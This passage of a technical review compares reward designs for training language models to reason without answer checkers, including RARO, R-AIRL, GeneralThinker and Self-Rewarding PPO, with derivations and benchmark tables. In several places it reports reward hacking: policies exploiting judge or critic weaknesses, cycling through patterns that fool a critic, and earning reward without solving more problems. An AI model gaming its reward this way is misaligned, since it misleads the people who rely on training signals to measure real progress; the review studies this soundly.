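Long reasoning traces also weaken the theoretical guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that raising the total of r̂ by m raises the true reward by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the maximum length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's reward. With their limit of 1,024 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the total of r̂ would have to rise by more than 20 before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

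### What the ratio can add to SFT

The reward comes entirely from two models trained on the same demonstrations, so it isn't obvious why optimising it should improve on SFT. A simplified version of the training problem helps. Suppose the policy q maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from p_ref, a measure of how far q has moved from the reference:

Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p_ref(y) )

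Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives log q(y) = log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant. The best policy is therefore

q(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

With r = log(p_SFT / p_ref), this becomes

q(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · ( p_SFT(y) / p_ref(y) )^(1/β)

At β = 1, the reference cancels and q is the SFT model again. A policy that starts from the SFT model has then nothing to gain. Below 1, the policy moves past the SFT model, further in the direction that fine-tuning had already taken it. With two possible outputs, p_ref = (0.5, 0.5) and p_SFT = (0.8, 0.2), the results are:

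| β | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | (0.67, 0.33) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| 0.5 | (0.94, 0.06) |
| 0.2 | (0.999, 0.001) |

This sharpens the policy, concentrating it on outputs that the SFT model already favoured. If the first output is correct, pass@1 on this question rises from 80% to 94% at β = 0.5, although the model hasn't learned anything new. If the second is correct, pass@1 falls from 20% to 6%. A majority vote over samples from the SFT model would produce a similar gain in the first case, so it is a natural control for any claim that this reward improves reasoning.

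When the reference isn't uniform, a weak penalty can make an output that is still rare after SFT the policy's most common one. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 under the reference and 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 after SFT. The third output has the highest reward because its probability has tripled. The best policy gives it a probability of 8% at β = 0.5 and 69% at β = 0.2.

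The penalty in Dense-Path REINFORCE has a weight of only 0.00001, and Li and colleagues don't name its reference model. At that weight, the formula would put almost all the probability on a single output. The small learning rate and the length of training probably do more than the penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

Sharpening could explain much of the gain in win rates, but lower randomness alone doesn't explain all of it. Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, for both their model and the SFT model, and theirs kept its advantage on LIMA at every temperature they tried. The reward without a checkpoint, which favours text that is likely under the SFT model, did no better than SFT, although its bias towards short answers makes that comparison harder to interpret.

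A direct test would apply the formula during decoding, without reinforcement learning. Applied one token at a time, the formula is the mixing rule TARo uses, with the checkpoint as the base model, the SFT model as the reward model and a weight of 1/β, which is above 1 when β is below 1. This method only approximates the best policy over whole outputs, but if it performed as well as Dense-Path REINFORCE, the training stage would add little. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison.

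Two other parts of the method may contribute. First, the policy trains on its own samples, so it gets feedback in contexts the demonstrations never covered, though the value of that feedback depends on how well the SFT model generalises to those contexts. Second, a halfway checkpoint used as the reference may already have learned the general format of the demonstrations, so the ratio would depend little on format and mostly reward what the model learned later. The best results came with a mid-run checkpoint, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one about the size of the signal.

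### A test on school mathematics

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests a closely related method on two reasoning benchmarks. Its reward is log(p_SFT / p_pretrained) for the whole response, given once at the end, so the reference is the model before any fine-tuning. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which does train a second network, and a much larger penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.5. The reinforcement-learning stage uses new prompts from a general instruction dataset, without expert answers.

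SFT used Tulu, a large mixed instruction dataset, sometimes followed by 9,000 answers from GPT-4 and then by another 40,000 Tulu examples. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model and SFT data | Pretrained | After SFT | After Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Tulu | 37.3 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu and GPT-4 answers | 37.3 | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| Mistral-7B, the same and more Tulu | 37.3 | 27.5 | 30.6 |
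| LLaMA3-8B, Tulu and GPT-4 answers | 50.1 | 47.3 | 53.2 |

The second stage added only half a point where SFT had improved mathematics accuracy. The gains were larger where SFT had reduced accuracy, a drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the shortage of mathematics in the GPT-4 answers. Sharpening doesn't easily explain this pattern, because moving further from the pretrained model in the direction of SFT should, on average, have reduced accuracy further. The new prompts or the penalty may have helped instead.

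Extending SFT on Tulu from two epochs to six was not a substitute, as it cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 46.5% to 29.0%. Results were mixed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With chain-of-thought prompting and SFT on Tulu alone, Mistral's score rose from 23.9% to 24.3%, while LLaMA3's fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the reward at every token, but response length degenerated. They used the pretrained model as the reference and trained with PPO, so it is hard to tell which difference from Dense-Path REINFORCE was responsible.

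### GeneralThinker: comparing a model with and without the answer

Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, build a token reward from the likelihoods of a different pair of models, one with the correct final answer in its prompt and one without it. Tokens that become more likely when the answer is available should lead towards it. The method needs only the final answer as a demonstration.

The method has two signals. The first scores a whole response. It keeps the policy's reasoning y_R, replaces the policy's own answer with the reference answer a*, and measures how likely the policy now finds that answer:

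r_LR = log π(a* | x, y_R)

GRPO turns this into an advantage A for each response, as it would with a verifier's reward. The second signal scores each reasoning token yₜ:

r_tok = log π(yₜ | x⁺, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the question, x⁺ is the question with the correct answer added, π is the current policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the initial model. If both terms used the same model and its probabilities were consistent, then by Bayes' theorem r_tok would equal the change in the answer's log-probability from writing that token. A token with probability 0.3 given the answer and 0.1 without it would triple the answer's probability. But π moves away from π_ref during training, so r_tok also reflects changes unrelated to the answer.

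Piao and Park use the token signal only to adjust the response's advantage. Within each reasoning trace, they subtract the mean of r_tok and divide by its standard deviation, clip the result to between −2 and 2, and centre it on zero again. They then divide by the largest absolute value in the trace (or by 1, if that is larger) to get a weight ωₜ between −1 and 1. The final advantage for each token is

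Aₜ = A + λ · |A| · ωₜ

With λ = 0.1, the tokens in a response with an advantage of 1.5 get advantages between 1.35 and 1.65. The token signal can therefore redistribute credit within a response, but it can't make a positive advantage negative.

Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 21,000 questions and tested it on eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and science and four in general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows average accuracy.

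| Training signal | Maths and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.76 | 31.21 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.48 | 34.56 |
| Likelihood of the answer only | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| With token signal, no clipping or sign control | 31.93 | 34.31 |
| Full method | 33.97 | 37.04 |

The raw token signal lowered the general average by about two points, but adding the controls produced a small gain instead. More than half of the 2.48-point gain in maths and science over the likelihood reward came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has about 40 questions and that the rise amounts to four more correct answers. Without AMC23, the average gain is 1.2 points.

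The choice of λ raises further doubts. At λ = 0 the method reduces to the likelihood reward, which averaged 36.37% on the general benchmarks. The average was 34.51% at λ = 0.05, 37.04% at 0.1 and 34.96% at 0.2. A real effect would be unlikely to reverse direction twice over such a small range. Differences of about two points between training runs would explain the pattern and would be as large as most of the reported gains. Piao and Park also compared these settings on the benchmarks they used for the main results.

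Simpler methods don't reward individual tokens, and reward a chain of thought only for how likely it makes the reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, found that such rewards worked about as well as right-or-wrong rewards on short mathematical answers. On long answers, the best of them only matched SFT, and the chain of thought shrank to a few tokens.

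Piao and Park acknowledge that their token signal may respond to wording, formatting or cues that give the answer away. In the odd-numbers question, a model with "100" in its prompt is much more likely than one without it to write "100" early in its reasoning. A trace that states the total before working it out could then get extra reward at that token.

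## RARO: a policy and a critic trained against each other on expert answers

Cai and colleagues presented RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Like likelihood-based rewards, it uses questions with expert answers but no reasoning traces. A critic compares the policy's answer with the expert's, and the critic's judgment is the reward, so RARO doesn't need to compute how probable the expert's answer is.

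### From an intractable likelihood to a reward gradient

Let q be the question, a the answer and z the chain of thought. The probability that a reasoning model answers a is

π(a | q) = Σ_z π(z | q) · π(a | q, z)

SFT on final answers cannot optimise this sum. Sampling estimates it badly because a few rare chains can make up most of it. If one chain in a thousand leads to the expert's answer, a group of 16 samples contains such a chain only 1.6% of the time.

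One workaround is to reward each sampled chain with log π(a | q, z), as GeneralThinker does. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this reward is never higher than the log of the sum, so raising it raises a lower bound on the likelihood. Cai and colleagues call this approach RL-Logit and use it as a baseline. For RARO they take a different route, through a reward r(a, q) that depends only on the question and the answer:

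1. Assume that the policy maximises r minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. As in the analysis of Dense-Path REINFORCE, the best policy is then π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q), where Z(q) makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Take the log-likelihood of an expert answer under this policy, which is log π_ref(a | q) + r(a, q)/β − log Z(q). The first term contains the intractable sum, but it doesn't depend on r, so it disappears from the gradient.
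3. Differentiate log Z(q). The result is 1/β times the average gradient of r over answers sampled from π*.
4. Combine the terms. The gradient is (1/β) · (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over policy answers).

Following this gradient raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of policy answers. Suppose the expert always answers 100 to the odd-numbers question, and the policy answers 100 with probability 0.4, 90 with probability 0.5 and 110 with probability 0.1. If the reward is a separate number for each answer, the gradients for 100, 90 and 110 are 0.6/β, −0.5/β and −0.1/β. The reward for 100 rises because the expert gives that answer more often than the policy does. When the policy gives each answer as often as the expert does, the gradient is zero. Estimating the gradient requires only sampled answers, not the probabilities of the reasoning chains that led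 to them.

The derivation is exact only if the policy is already optimal for the current reward, but Cai and colleagues use whatever policy they have at that step. They also set β to 0.001, so a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000, far more than training achieves in practice. The derivation therefore justifies the direction of the updates but doesn't predict where training will end.

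### A critic that labels one answer at a time

In the simplest version of the game, the critic is a language model that receives a question and one answer, reasons about them, and outputs "expert" or "policy". The reward r is the probability of the first label minus the probability of the second. Since the critic also reasons before its verdict, these probabilities are sums over chains too, so Cai and colleagues estimate r from one sampled verdict:

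R_policy = +1 if the verdict is "expert", −1 if it is "policy"

R_critic = +1 if the verdict is correct, −1 if it is wrong

They show that training the critic on R_critic follows the reward gradient above, so GRPO can train both roles.

If the expert is three times as likely as the policy to write an answer, the ideal discriminator gives that answer a 0.75 probability of coming from the expert. This critic is instead rewarded for correct labels, so the best critic labels that answer "expert" every time. Its label shows which of the two is more likely to write the answer, but not how much more likely.

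Close to the optimum, the critic's verdict carries no information. When the expert and the policy are equally likely to write an answer, every labelling strategy earns the critic the same reward, so it can only guess. The 16 answers in a group then receive +1 or −1 at random, and GRPO reinforces those that happened to get +1. Cai and colleagues observed this as high variance in the policy's reward during training. They also point out that the critic's task gets harder as the policy improves, because the critic has no reference answer to compare with.

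### A critic that compares two answers

The version that Cai and colleagues adopted gives the critic the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer. It chooses the better one or declares a tie:

R_critic = 1 if the critic picks the expert's answer, τ_crit for a tie, 0 otherwise

R_policy = 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, τ_pol for a tie, 0 otherwise

On the mathematics tasks, τ_crit is 0.55 and τ_pol is 0.6. The possible pay-offs for one pair are:

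| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

In the earlier odd-numbers question, the expert's answer is 100. If the policy also answers 100, the critic cannot tell the two answers apart. A tie earns the critic 0.55 and guessing would earn it 0.5 on average, so its best choice is to declare a tie, and the policy gets 0.6. If the policy answers 90, a critic that works out the sum picks 100 and gets 1, while the policy gets 0.

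Suppose the expert's answer is 100, the policy samples 100, 100, 90 and 110, and the critic makes no mistakes. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0. RARO subtracts the group mean but skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. A verifier would rank the answers the same way. But when the critic errs, the policy can get a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, more than it can get by matching the expert exactly.

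The critic may also call a tie when an answer is wrong. With τ_crit at 0.55, it does better by calling a tie whenever its chance of finding the expert's answer is below 55%, whether because the answers are equally good or because the problem is too hard for it. During training, the share of ties settled at around 70% after about 150 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems in DeepMath, the mathematics dataset used for the ablations, so many of those ties probably involved a wrong answer. For poetry, τ_crit is 0.5, so a tie never has a higher expected reward than the critic's best guess.

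The critic also gets guidance from outside the demonstrations. Its mathematics prompt calls it an expert critic and asks it to "determine which one is correct", although it is rewarded for finding the expert's answer. The policy's reward therefore depends from the first step on how the starting model judges correctness.

### One model in both roles

A single language model serves as both the policy and the critic, which saves memory. Cai and colleagues also expected training in each role to improve the other. Each training batch mixes outputs from the two roles, and a weight sets how much each contributes to the loss. The critic's share is 1/2 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, 8/9 on DeepMath and 2/3 on poetry.

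Half of the critic's training pairs come from the current batch, and the other half come from a replay buffer of earlier policy answers. Without the buffer, the critic forgets the policy's old tricks, so the policy can return to them. The buffer stores only the answers, and the critic judges them again each time.

The critic's own chain of thought turned out to be essential. Without it, the critic declared a tie on every pair, which gave every policy answer the same reward, and the policy stopped learning. The other ablations, on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, were less dramatic:

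| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie verdict | 38.6 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Cai and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±1.9 points for the full method. That is almost exactly the sampling error expected from a test set of 635 problems, so it doesn't seem to include variation between training runs. Sharing one model between the policy and the critic raised accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 12 problems, which is weak evidence that sharing helps. In RAL, Bou and colleagues instead gave the judge its own model so that they could make it larger than the policy.

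The evidence for the replay buffer is stronger, because removing it changed how training behaved as well as the final score. Without it, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the policy cycling through patterns that briefly fooled the critic. The critic eventually broke down and output only ties, and training stopped making progress. The 35.4% score probably understates the damage, since they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and choosing it that way relies on a verifier.

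### Comparison with a verifier

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruction models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a limit of 2,048 tokens of reasoning. They used two tasks with a verifier, which they withheld from RARO's training reward:

- Countdown asks for an expression that combines four given integers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for 131,000 puzzles, leaving out any it couldn't solve. Checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic, but finding one takes a search.
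- DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Checking an answer often means solving the problem again. The dataset also includes reasoning traces, which Cai and colleagues discarded.

They compared RARO with RLVR, with SFT, which it also beat on every task, and with three other methods that don't use a verifier. In rationalisation, the starting model writes an explanation for each expert answer, and SFT trains on the explanation and answer together. Iterative DPO trains the model over three rounds to prefer the expert's answer to one it sampled. RL-Logit uses the likelihood reward described above. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the best round for Iterative DPO and the better of two variants for RL-Logit.

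| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Rationalisation | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

RARO achieved 94% of RLVR's improvement over the starting model on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath. It trailed RLVR by 3.3 points on Countdown and by 6.7 to 9.6 points on DeepMath. In the conference's lay summary, Cai and colleagues describe RARO as coming close to training with a checker, which fits the Countdown result better than the DeepMath results.

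The difference probably comes from how hard it is to check an answer. In a Countdown sample, the critic evaluates both expressions, gets 24 and 87, and picks the first. In a DeepMath sample, it has to work out a double integral before it can choose between two values. The expert's answer on DeepMath is the dataset's correct answer, so RARO has the same information as RLVR except for the label marking which answer is right. Much of the gap to RLVR therefore probably comes from the critic's mistakes.

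RL-Logit may have failed on Countdown because of its reward formula. One variant multiplies the answer's log-probability by 0.1 and cuts it off at −1, so every chain that leaves the expert's expression with a log-probability below −10 gets the same reward. Most puzzles have more than one valid way to write a solution, which makes any particular expression unlikely. Cai and colleagues suggest more generally that the starting model's probabilities weren't informative enough.

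A simpler reward narrows RARO's lead over the methods without a verifier. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the textual similarity between its answer and the expert's, without a critic. With this reward, standard GRPO reached 45.1% on Countdown and 38.5% on DeepMath. Their own variant, which replaces GRPO's normalised advantages with softmax weights, reached 48.4% and 39.7%. RARO's scores in their table are identical to the published ones, so they probably didn't retrain it. On these figures, RARO's critic adds 6.0 points on Countdown and 1.6 on DeepMath over the better similarity-based method.

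RARO taught the model to search. In one Countdown trace with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, the policy makes 19 failed attempts before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. Along the way it repeats several expressions and twice calls a result of 50 "too low". The critic judges only the final answer, so the reward doesn't directly discourage such repetition and mistakes.

RARO's accuracy on Countdown rose with the token limit for reasoning, from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 40.9% with 512, 51.2% with 1,024 and 54.4% with 2,048. The model trained with 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% when it could use 4,096 at test time. RLVR's 57.7% is for 2,048 tokens, so this doesn't show that RARO overtook it. When model size increased from 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.7% and RLVR's fell from 57.7% to 53.5%. The drop in both suggests that the cause lies outside the critic.

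RARO also takes longer to train than RLVR. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. On Countdown, RARO also needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy because the critic has to become useful first.

### A tournament at test time

Because the critic compares pairs of answers, it can also rerank answers after training. Cai and colleagues sample up to 16 answers and run a knockout tournament in which four critic verdicts decide each match. With 16 answers there are 15 matches, which require 60 critic outputs in addition to the answers. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath.

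| Model | RARO, one answer | RARO, tournament of 16 | RLVR, one answer | RLVR, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 41.6 | 53.6 | 50.9 | 59.7 or 66.1 |
| 3B | 47.5 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 67.5 or 75.8 |
| 7B | 57.8 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 76.9 |

Cai and colleagues give two sets of RLVR figures for the smaller models. The higher set comes from using the correct answer to choose among the 16 answers, which is impossible in real use. The lower set comes from a comparison that used the same tournament settings as RARO. The tournament raised RARO's scores by 10.4 to 12.0 points, but RARO stayed behind RLVR on both measures. On Countdown, where answers are easy to check, RARO scored higher than RLVR, 75.0% to 71.0%.

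These gains suggest that the critic can often recognise a better answer, but they don't show how much the critic improves on selection methods that need less compute. The published comparisons don't include a majority vote over the same 16 answers, which would need no critic.

### Poetry and the GPT-5 judge

Poetry is the only one of the three tasks that really lacks a verifier. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 English-language poems from the Poetry Foundation website, had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each, and used the original poem as the expert answer. They held back 256 poems for testing. GPT-5 scored each generated poem for literary quality and how well it followed the prompt, on a scale converted to 0–100. In a separate test, GPT-5 chose between the generated poem and the expert's. Each cell in the table shows the average score, followed by the percentage of comparisons the generated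 poems won.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.0 / 0.0 | 46.5 / 0.0 | 54.0 / 1.2 |
| Rationalisation | 35.6 / 0.8 | 30.8 / 0.4 | 57.7 / 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.6 / 0.0 | 69.8 / 6.6 | 66.5 / 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 36.4 / 0.0 | 46.9 / 0.4 | 55.4 / 3.9 |
| RARO | 67.8 / 7.8 | 71.9 / 17.2 | 77.3 / 25.0 |

RARO had the best result in every column. At 7 billion parameters it won 64 of the 256 comparisons, while a policy that GPT-5 rated equal to the expert would win about half. Iterative DPO came within 2.1 points of RARO's score at 3 billion parameters but won far fewer comparisons. Training was less steady than on mathematics. For the largest model, the rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated, as did the validation score, although the score trended upwards overall.

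The result is more credible because RARO's training reward came from its own critic, while GPT-5 served as a separate judge. Using the same judge for both would have been risky, since *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter policy could, with enough training, discover patterns that exploit much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. RARO's policy had no direct way to learn GPT-5's weaknesses. However, GPT-5 also wrote the prompts, and its scores depend partly on how well a poem follows them. The policy wrote its poems in response to those prompts, which the human poets never saw.

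The evidence on language models as poetry judges is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) found that two older models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, sorted poems by quality more accurately than non-experts did. But in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 generated poems in the Tang style, and their ratings differed sharply from those of the language-model judges, which had missed serious faults in metre and tone. The second result may not carry over to the free verse in RARO's published samples, because Tang verse follows much stricter rules, but it shows that several models can agree and still be wrong.

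RARO's critic may also have learned little about poetic quality. On DeepMath, letting the 1.5-billion-parameter critic choose among 16 answers in a tournament added 12 points. On poetry, the average score was 67.7 with the tournament and 67.8 without it, though the larger models gained about two points. If the critic's preferences had matched GPT-5's, choosing the best of 16 poems should have raised the score, unless the poems were all very similar. In one published sample, the critic prefers a poem partly for its "more static and inventive feeling", which is hard to interpret as a standard of quality. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may favour very different answers at different points in training and that they couldn't extract a stable rubric from it.

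The similarity reward raises the same doubt. Hernandez and colleagues report a poetry score of 68.0, about the same as RARO's 67.8, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method, using textual similarity to the expert's poem as the reward. Their scores for the starting model and SFT are identical to those of Cai and colleagues, which suggests that both used the same test, but they cite the technical report of a different model, Qwen3, for the judge. If the scores are comparable, a model rewarded only for overlap with the expert's text can score as well with the judge as one trained against a critic that reasons about poems.

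## R-AIRL: a token-level reward learned from full expert traces

R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning) needs the expert's complete trace, whereas RARO learns from final answers alone. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar described an early form of the method in *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and presented a revised form at ICML in 2026. They changed how they label the training data between versions, and several of the main results changed too.

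The policy and the discriminator are separate models, and the discriminator is smaller. The early experiments paired Qwen2.5-7B with a discriminator of 1.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with one of 1 billion. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy with GRPO.

AIRL's main idea was to build the policy's own probability into the discriminator. R-AIRL drops this and uses an ordinary classifier, so in form it is closer to GAIL. Its labels, unlike GAIL's, don't simply separate expert text from policy text.

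### Labels from answer agreement

Let O(y) be the final answer in a trace y, and let y_E be the expert's trace for the same question. The discriminator trains on two sets:

positive = expert traces + policy traces with O(y) = O(y_E)

negative = policy traces with O(y) ≠ O(y_E) + expert traces with injected errors

For the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19, the labels would be:

| Trace | Source | Label |
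|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of 20 make 100 | Expert | positive |
| Ten odd numbers, and 10² = 100 | Policy | positive |
| Four pairs of 20 make 100 | Policy | positive |
| Five pairs of 20 make 90 | Policy | negative |
| Five pairs of 20 make 103 | Expert, with an injected error | negative |

The labels depend only on the final answer, so the n² solution counts as good even though the expert never wrote it, and so does the solution with two cancelling errors. The corrupted expert trace has the expert's wording but a negative label, to break the link between style and label.

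For GSM8K, the errors come from flipping the sign of an arithmetic operation, shifting a number by a small random amount, or swapping the final answer with an earlier intermediate result. Edits like these make little sense for a clinical argument, so for the medical dataset MedReason and the science benchmark MMLU-Pro, a strong language model wrote plausible but incorrect reasoning instead. In early experiments, a Llama policy solved 49% of problems when the discriminator was trained with injected errors and 31% when it was not.

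This labelling weakens the style shortcut but doesn't remove it. If the data contain equal numbers of intact and corrupted expert traces, and every example has the same weight, the expert's wording doesn't predict the label, but the policy's wording does unless exactly half of its attempts are right. If a quarter are right, the policy's wording appears in three negatives for every positive, which gives log-odds of −1.10, and the discriminator can still gain by favouring text that reads like the expert's. If three-quarters are right, the sign reverses and the policy's style becomes evidence of a correct answer.

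Fanconi and colleagues stress that comparing two final answers needs no external verifier. On GSM8K this distinction is small, because a verifier there also compares two final numbers. R-AIRL uses the comparison to label the discriminator's training data, not as the reward itself. The trained discriminator can then score traces for which no correct answer has been supplied. The labelling requires answers short enough to match, so it would not work for literature reviews, because two good reviews will differ in wording. Fanconi and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

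### From token scores to a single advantage

The discriminator is a token classifier. At each token yₜ it outputs D(yₜ), the estimated probability that the trace is positive, given the question and the text so far. A mask mₜ, equal to 1 or 0, selects the tokens that count in the loss for a trace of T tokens:

L = − E_pos[ (1/T) Σₜ mₜ log D(yₜ) ] − E_neg[ (1/T) Σₜ mₜ log(1 − D(yₜ)) ]

The mask sets the reward granularity. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version every 15th token, and the dense version every token. The appendix also covers a step-wise version, which scores the ends of sentences or reasoning steps.

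The reward at a scored token is the discriminator's log-odds. Unscored tokens take the reward of the next scored token, which is called backfilling. In the sparse version, only the last token is scored, so every token in the trace gets its reward. R-AIRL then clips every reward to a fixed range, because log-odds grow without limit as the discriminator becomes certain.

Every token gets the label of its whole trace, so in a solution that goes wrong only at the last step, the correct early steps are labelled negative too. An ideal classifier's score at a token would therefore estimate how often a solution that starts this way ends correctly. A sharp fall in the score suggests that the solution has just gone wrong.

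For the policy update, R-AIRL averages the token rewards over the trace, standardises the averages across the group of samples as GRPO does, and gives every token in the trace the resulting advantage. The update therefore raises or lowers the probability of the wrong step and the sound steps before it together, despite those falls in reward. Dense-Path REINFORCE instead gives each token its own return.

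So sparse and dense rewards differ only in how they reduce a trace to one number, and the averaging can produce odd rankings. Suppose two sampled 45-token solutions receive the scores below, with rewards clipped at ±2. The scores are invented, on the assumption that most solutions starting with pairs have ended well in training and most starting with n² have not.

| Trace | Tokens 1–15 | Tokens 16–30 | Tokens 31–45 | Interval reward | Sparse reward |
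|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, wrong at the last step (90) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.33 | −2.0 |
| n² rule, correct (100) | −0.8 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

The discriminator scores both endings correctly, but the interval reward ranks the wrong solution higher because the discriminator rated two-thirds of it as promising. If these two traces were the whole group, standardising would turn the gap of 0.13 into advantages of +1 and −1, and training would make every token of the wrong solution more likely. The sparse reward would reverse these advantages.

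### Keeping the discriminator ahead of the policy

If the discriminator gets only one update for each policy update, it falls behind, and the policy can exploit its mistakes. To address this, R-AIRL begins joint training after a 250-step warm-up and then takes several discriminator gradient steps for each policy step. The discriminator samples its examples from two replay buffers like RARO's, one of positive and one of negative traces.

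Early experiments also included a Wasserstein loss, a common remedy for unstable adversarial training that replaces the classifier's probability with an unbounded score. It lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points for three of the four policies and raised it by 7 for the fourth. Accuracy also varied with the discriminator. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, it was 71% with a general discriminator of 1.5 billion parameters, 66% with one of 0.5 billion, and 65% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

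These measures didn't always work. The training curves show the learned reward, the discriminator's accuracy and the share of problems the policy solves. In some runs the reward rose but the share of solved problems did not, which means the policy was getting better at earning reward from the discriminator without getting better at the task. Fanconi and colleagues found this more often with dense rewards, and suggest that denser rewards overfit to local cues.

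They regard a fall in the discriminator's accuracy towards 50% as a good sign if the policy is also solving more problems, since policy traces may have become hard to tell from the expert's. This interpretation makes sense for a discriminator trained only to identify a trace's source. With agreement labels, 50% accuracy means that the discriminator can no longer tell matching answers from mismatched ones, or intact expert traces from corrupted ones, so its reward is close to noise.

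### Sparse, interval and dense rewards compared

The main experiments trained three instruction-tuned models on each of the three datasets. The table shows pass@1 in per cent, and the outcome-reward column gives results for GRPO with a true right-or-wrong reward. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.3 to ±2.6 points.

| Dataset | Policy | Outcome reward | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
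| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 91.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 57.1 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
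| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

In the main results, the sparse reward was the best of the three in seven of the nine settings. In this fuller table from the appendix, it is the best in six, because the dense reward leads on two of the medical rows by half a point or less, which is a tie. The differences on GSM8K are too large to be ties. With Qwen2.5-7B, the dense reward reached 38.4%, less than half of what the same policy reached with the sparse reward.

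Fanconi and colleagues' explanation is that a discriminator separates good traces from bad ones more easily when it has the whole trace rather than a fragment. The averaging probably adds to the problem, because only one of the hundreds of scores covers the finished solution.

With the sparse reward, R-AIRL trails the true outcome reward by 1.2 to 5.2 points (3.2 on average), compared with 6.7 to 9.6 points for RARO on DeepMath. The datasets differ, and R-AIRL also has the advantage of labels that already record which answers match the expert's, while RARO's critic has to judge which of two answers is right.

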